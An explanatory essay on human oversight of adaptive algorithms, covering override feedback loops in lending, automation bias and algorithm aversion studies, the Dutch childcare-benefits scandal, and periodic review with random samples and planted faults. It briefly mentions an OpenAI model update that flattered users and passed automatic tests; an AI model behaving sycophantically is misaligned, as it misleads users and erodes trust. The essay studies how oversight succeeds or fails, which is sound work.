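These results concern the models' behaviour. It is harder to verify OpenAI's promise to hold back a popular update if its testers object. That check is still needed, because GPT-5 launched with a router that chooses which model answers each request and keeps learning from signals that include user preferences.

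### Overriding decisions and reviewing the system

OpenAI's testers reviewed a whole version of a model, but most research on human oversight is about people who see an algorithm's advice on one case and can overrule it. An override affects only that case if the system is locked, but it can also change what an adaptive system learns.

*Feedback Loops in Machine Learning* (Bauer, Heigl and colleagues, 2024) simulated an investment game using existing data about people's behaviour. The game resembles lending, because the model's predictions help determine who receives money and therefore whose outcomes enter the next round of training. In the simulations, continual updating could reduce discrimination and improve economic results over time. But people who could override the model could slow this self-correction and even make an initially unbiased model discriminatory.

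Suppose a bank lends to a group only while its model predicts that at least 70% of the group's borrowers will repay, and the true figure is 80%. The model starts with an estimate of 72%. It approves 100 loans to the group each month, and each batch of 100 results moves the estimate 5% of the way towards the observed rate. The estimate gets halfway to the true rate after 14 batches, or 14 months. If a loan officer rejects 90 of every 100 applicants the model approves, each batch takes 10 months to collect, and the same correction takes nearly 12 years.

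Overrides can also damage a model that starts with the right estimate. Suppose the bank re-estimates the repayment rate each month from that month's loans alone. With 100 loans, there is a 0.6% chance that the estimate falls below 70% in any month. With only the ten loans that the officer lets through, the chance is 12%. Over a year, the chance of at least one such month is 7% with 100 loans a month and 79% with ten. After such a month, the bank stops lending to the group, so no new repayments can correct the estimate.

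The simulation by Bauer and colleagues shows that overrides can have this effect, but it can't show how often real loan officers cause it. *Algorithmic Discrimination*, a summary of the wider project by SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, reasonably concludes that organizations should keep collecting data and updating their models, but also need safeguards against staff who continue to discriminate.

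Overrides could also help, because a loan officer who approves someone the model would have rejected gives the bank an outcome it would otherwise never see. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers lenders who review predictions a model is unsure about. It reports that a small group of decision-makers can recognize when the model lacks data on people like the applicant, and that their decisions are more accurate and fairer than the model's. But nobody has a reliable way to identify these people in advance. Overrides can also leave protected groups worse off than if the model had decided alone.

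The benefits office could identify good reviewers by checking some of the claims they remove from the program's list. If staff remove 50 claims a week, having other staff check a random tenth of them would give the office 65 results a quarter. If 20% of the checked claims contain errors, the same rate as among claims that stayed on the list, the removals aren't helping. If only 5% do, staff are using knowledge that isn't built into the program. The office should keep the results separate for each team and look for groups of claimants whose claims staff remove unusually often.

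The records reviewers use also matter. In an earlier working paper, *The Terminator of Social Welfare?*, Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues trained models with different degrees of bias against women to play a trust game. Each model decided whether to send a player's money to a partner, who could then send money back, and every transfer doubled in value. Participants had said in advance how they would respond to either choice, so the researchers also knew how the transfers a model didn't make would have turned out. When they looked only at the transfers that took place, all the models seemed equally accurate. Including the missing outcomes showed that the strongly biased models caused considerable losses. A reviewer who sees only the bank's approved loans could miss the same problem.

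### What reviewers miss

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. It finds that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them, and that by assuming they can, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

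One reason human reviewers miss algorithms' errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Working conditions make this worse. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's comment that the people overseeing how Google handles Gmail accounts flagged by its algorithms have tight schedules and many cases to review.

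Automation bias would also weaken a periodic review. If reviewers caught only a tenth of the faults because they saw the program's score first, they would need to find no faults in a sample of 2,995 claims, instead of 299, to show that the fault rate is below 1%.

However, people don't always follow the machine. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

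Some professionals chose without help. Others received grades from a "fair" program, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Professionals | Effect on choices by gender | Effect on choices by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
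| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair program | 474 | Preference for women disappeared | No reduction in bias |
| Generic program | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Despite the warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow the generic program than the fair one. But they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a program graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

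Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals relied on their own preferences about as much with a program as without one, so their biases remained even though the generic program influenced their choices. Oversight would fail whether it assumes that reviewers will obey the machine or that they will correct it.

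The experiment is good evidence that a warning is not enough to prevent discrimination. It is weaker evidence on whether people can catch factual errors, because the generic program was quite accurate and participants usually gained financially by following it. A reviewer checking for a misread income figure has a clearer task and no financial reason to accept the mistake.

Green defines human oversight as oversight of individual decisions, so the critique doesn't apply directly to periodic review. Green's proposed alternative is closer to periodic review. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight would work. The public could then examine and approve the case. For an adaptive system, the agency would have to repeat this process as the system changed, since the original justification might no longer apply.

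### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the closest real case to the invented benefits office. The tax authority wrongly accused many families of fraud and demanded large repayments. It had used a risk model to select applications for closer examination. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* explains that a member of staff had to review each application the model flagged, but received no information on why its risk score was high.

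This was a weak form of review. Staff who don't know the reasons for a score can't object to a bad reason, such as the applicant's nationality. A high score may also make an ordinary application look suspicious. The staff saw only one application at a time, which makes it hard to notice that the model treats a whole group differently.

Amnesty describes the model as a black box with a self-learning algorithm. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way. The same objection would apply to a locked model that used nationality. The case is strong evidence against uninformed review of single decisions, but it doesn't show that the model's own updates made the discrimination worse.

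### The case against human review

Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that people can't review as many decisions as machines make. If an organization had enough staff to examine every decision properly, those staff could make the decisions themselves. With fewer staff, the machine largely determines what they see. On social networks, for example, software flags suspicious posts and selects which of those a human moderator will examine.

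Clyde also argues that review can protect the company more than the public. A company can satisfy a legal duty by setting up a review department, whose reviewers then take responsibility for decisions they have little power to change. On this view, human review adds delays, costs and the reviewers' prejudices without changing what the organization had already planned to do.

The alternative to human review is to rely on automatic tests and limits, which are faster and treat every version alike. However, OpenAI's update passed its automatic tests, and the only warning before launch came from people. This is one case, and better tests would have caught the fault, but someone has to notice that a test is missing before it can be added.

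#### Delay and cost

The objection that human review is too slow applies most to reviewing each decision or each version. Reviewers could not keep up with a coding model that changes every five hours. Periodic review doesn't have to delay every update, because the system can keep working within its limits between reviews.

Random review would modestly reduce the number of errors the benefits office finds. Examining 299 random claims a quarter would use 4.6% of its 6,500 checks. The random checks would find about 12 errors, while the checks they replace would have found at most about 60, so the office would find up to 48 fewer errors.

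Whether this is worthwhile depends on the faults it finds. Suppose a fault makes the program miss 30 more errors a week, or 390 a quarter. A random sample of 299 claims has a 59% chance of including at least one of the affected claims. If reviewers recognize the fault when they see it, and it would otherwise last another quarter, the sample prevents 230 missed errors on average. That would justify the sample if such a fault arose about once every 14 months. If a fault makes the program miss only ten more errors a week, the sample prevents 34 on average, which is too few to justify it. The office would need to find small faults with less work, for example by comparing versions or reading complaints.

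This calculation counts only errors. It leaves out the harm to claimants whose payments stop, which is often the better reason for a review.

#### Bias

Blind review, in which people decide before they see the algorithm's advice, is the best answer to automation bias. Green discusses this approach, and the benefits office's reviewers already use it. But in an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals who worked without a program still favoured some applicants based on gender and nationality. The office should therefore also remove such details from the files when they are irrelevant to the claim.

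Planted cases can measure any bias that remains. Besides planting claims with known faults, the office could plant pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality, and give the two versions to different reviewers. If reviewers reject one version more often over many pairs, the office has found a bias. It should keep the planted claims out of the training data, and also exclude the reviewers' other judgements until it has checked them for bias.

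#### Ceremony

The best-supported criticism of human review is that it is only a formality. In interviews after the experiment, participants told Gaudeul and colleagues that they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Clyde describes a similar problem at Facebook, where research on how the company's algorithms spread extremism reached Mark Zuckerberg, but he decided against adequate changes.

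Independence helps with the first problem, since a reviewer whose career doesn't depend on the program has less reason to approve it. But an independent reviewer can be ignored as easily as any other, so independent reviewers also need the power to stop the system. They will sometimes stop a good update. A short pause limits the loss, and the office can require reviewers to say within a week what they would test and what result would satisfy them.

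The office can also test whether its reviews make any difference. If reviewers have approved every version for three years, the program may have been consistently good, or the reviewers may be approving whatever they receive. Someone outside the review team could give them a deliberately faulty version on a separate copy of the system. At OpenAI, a version trained to flatter users might have shown that the review lacked a test for sycophancy before a real update did. If the reviewers notice the fault but the manager proposes to release the version anyway, the office needs to change who makes the final decision.
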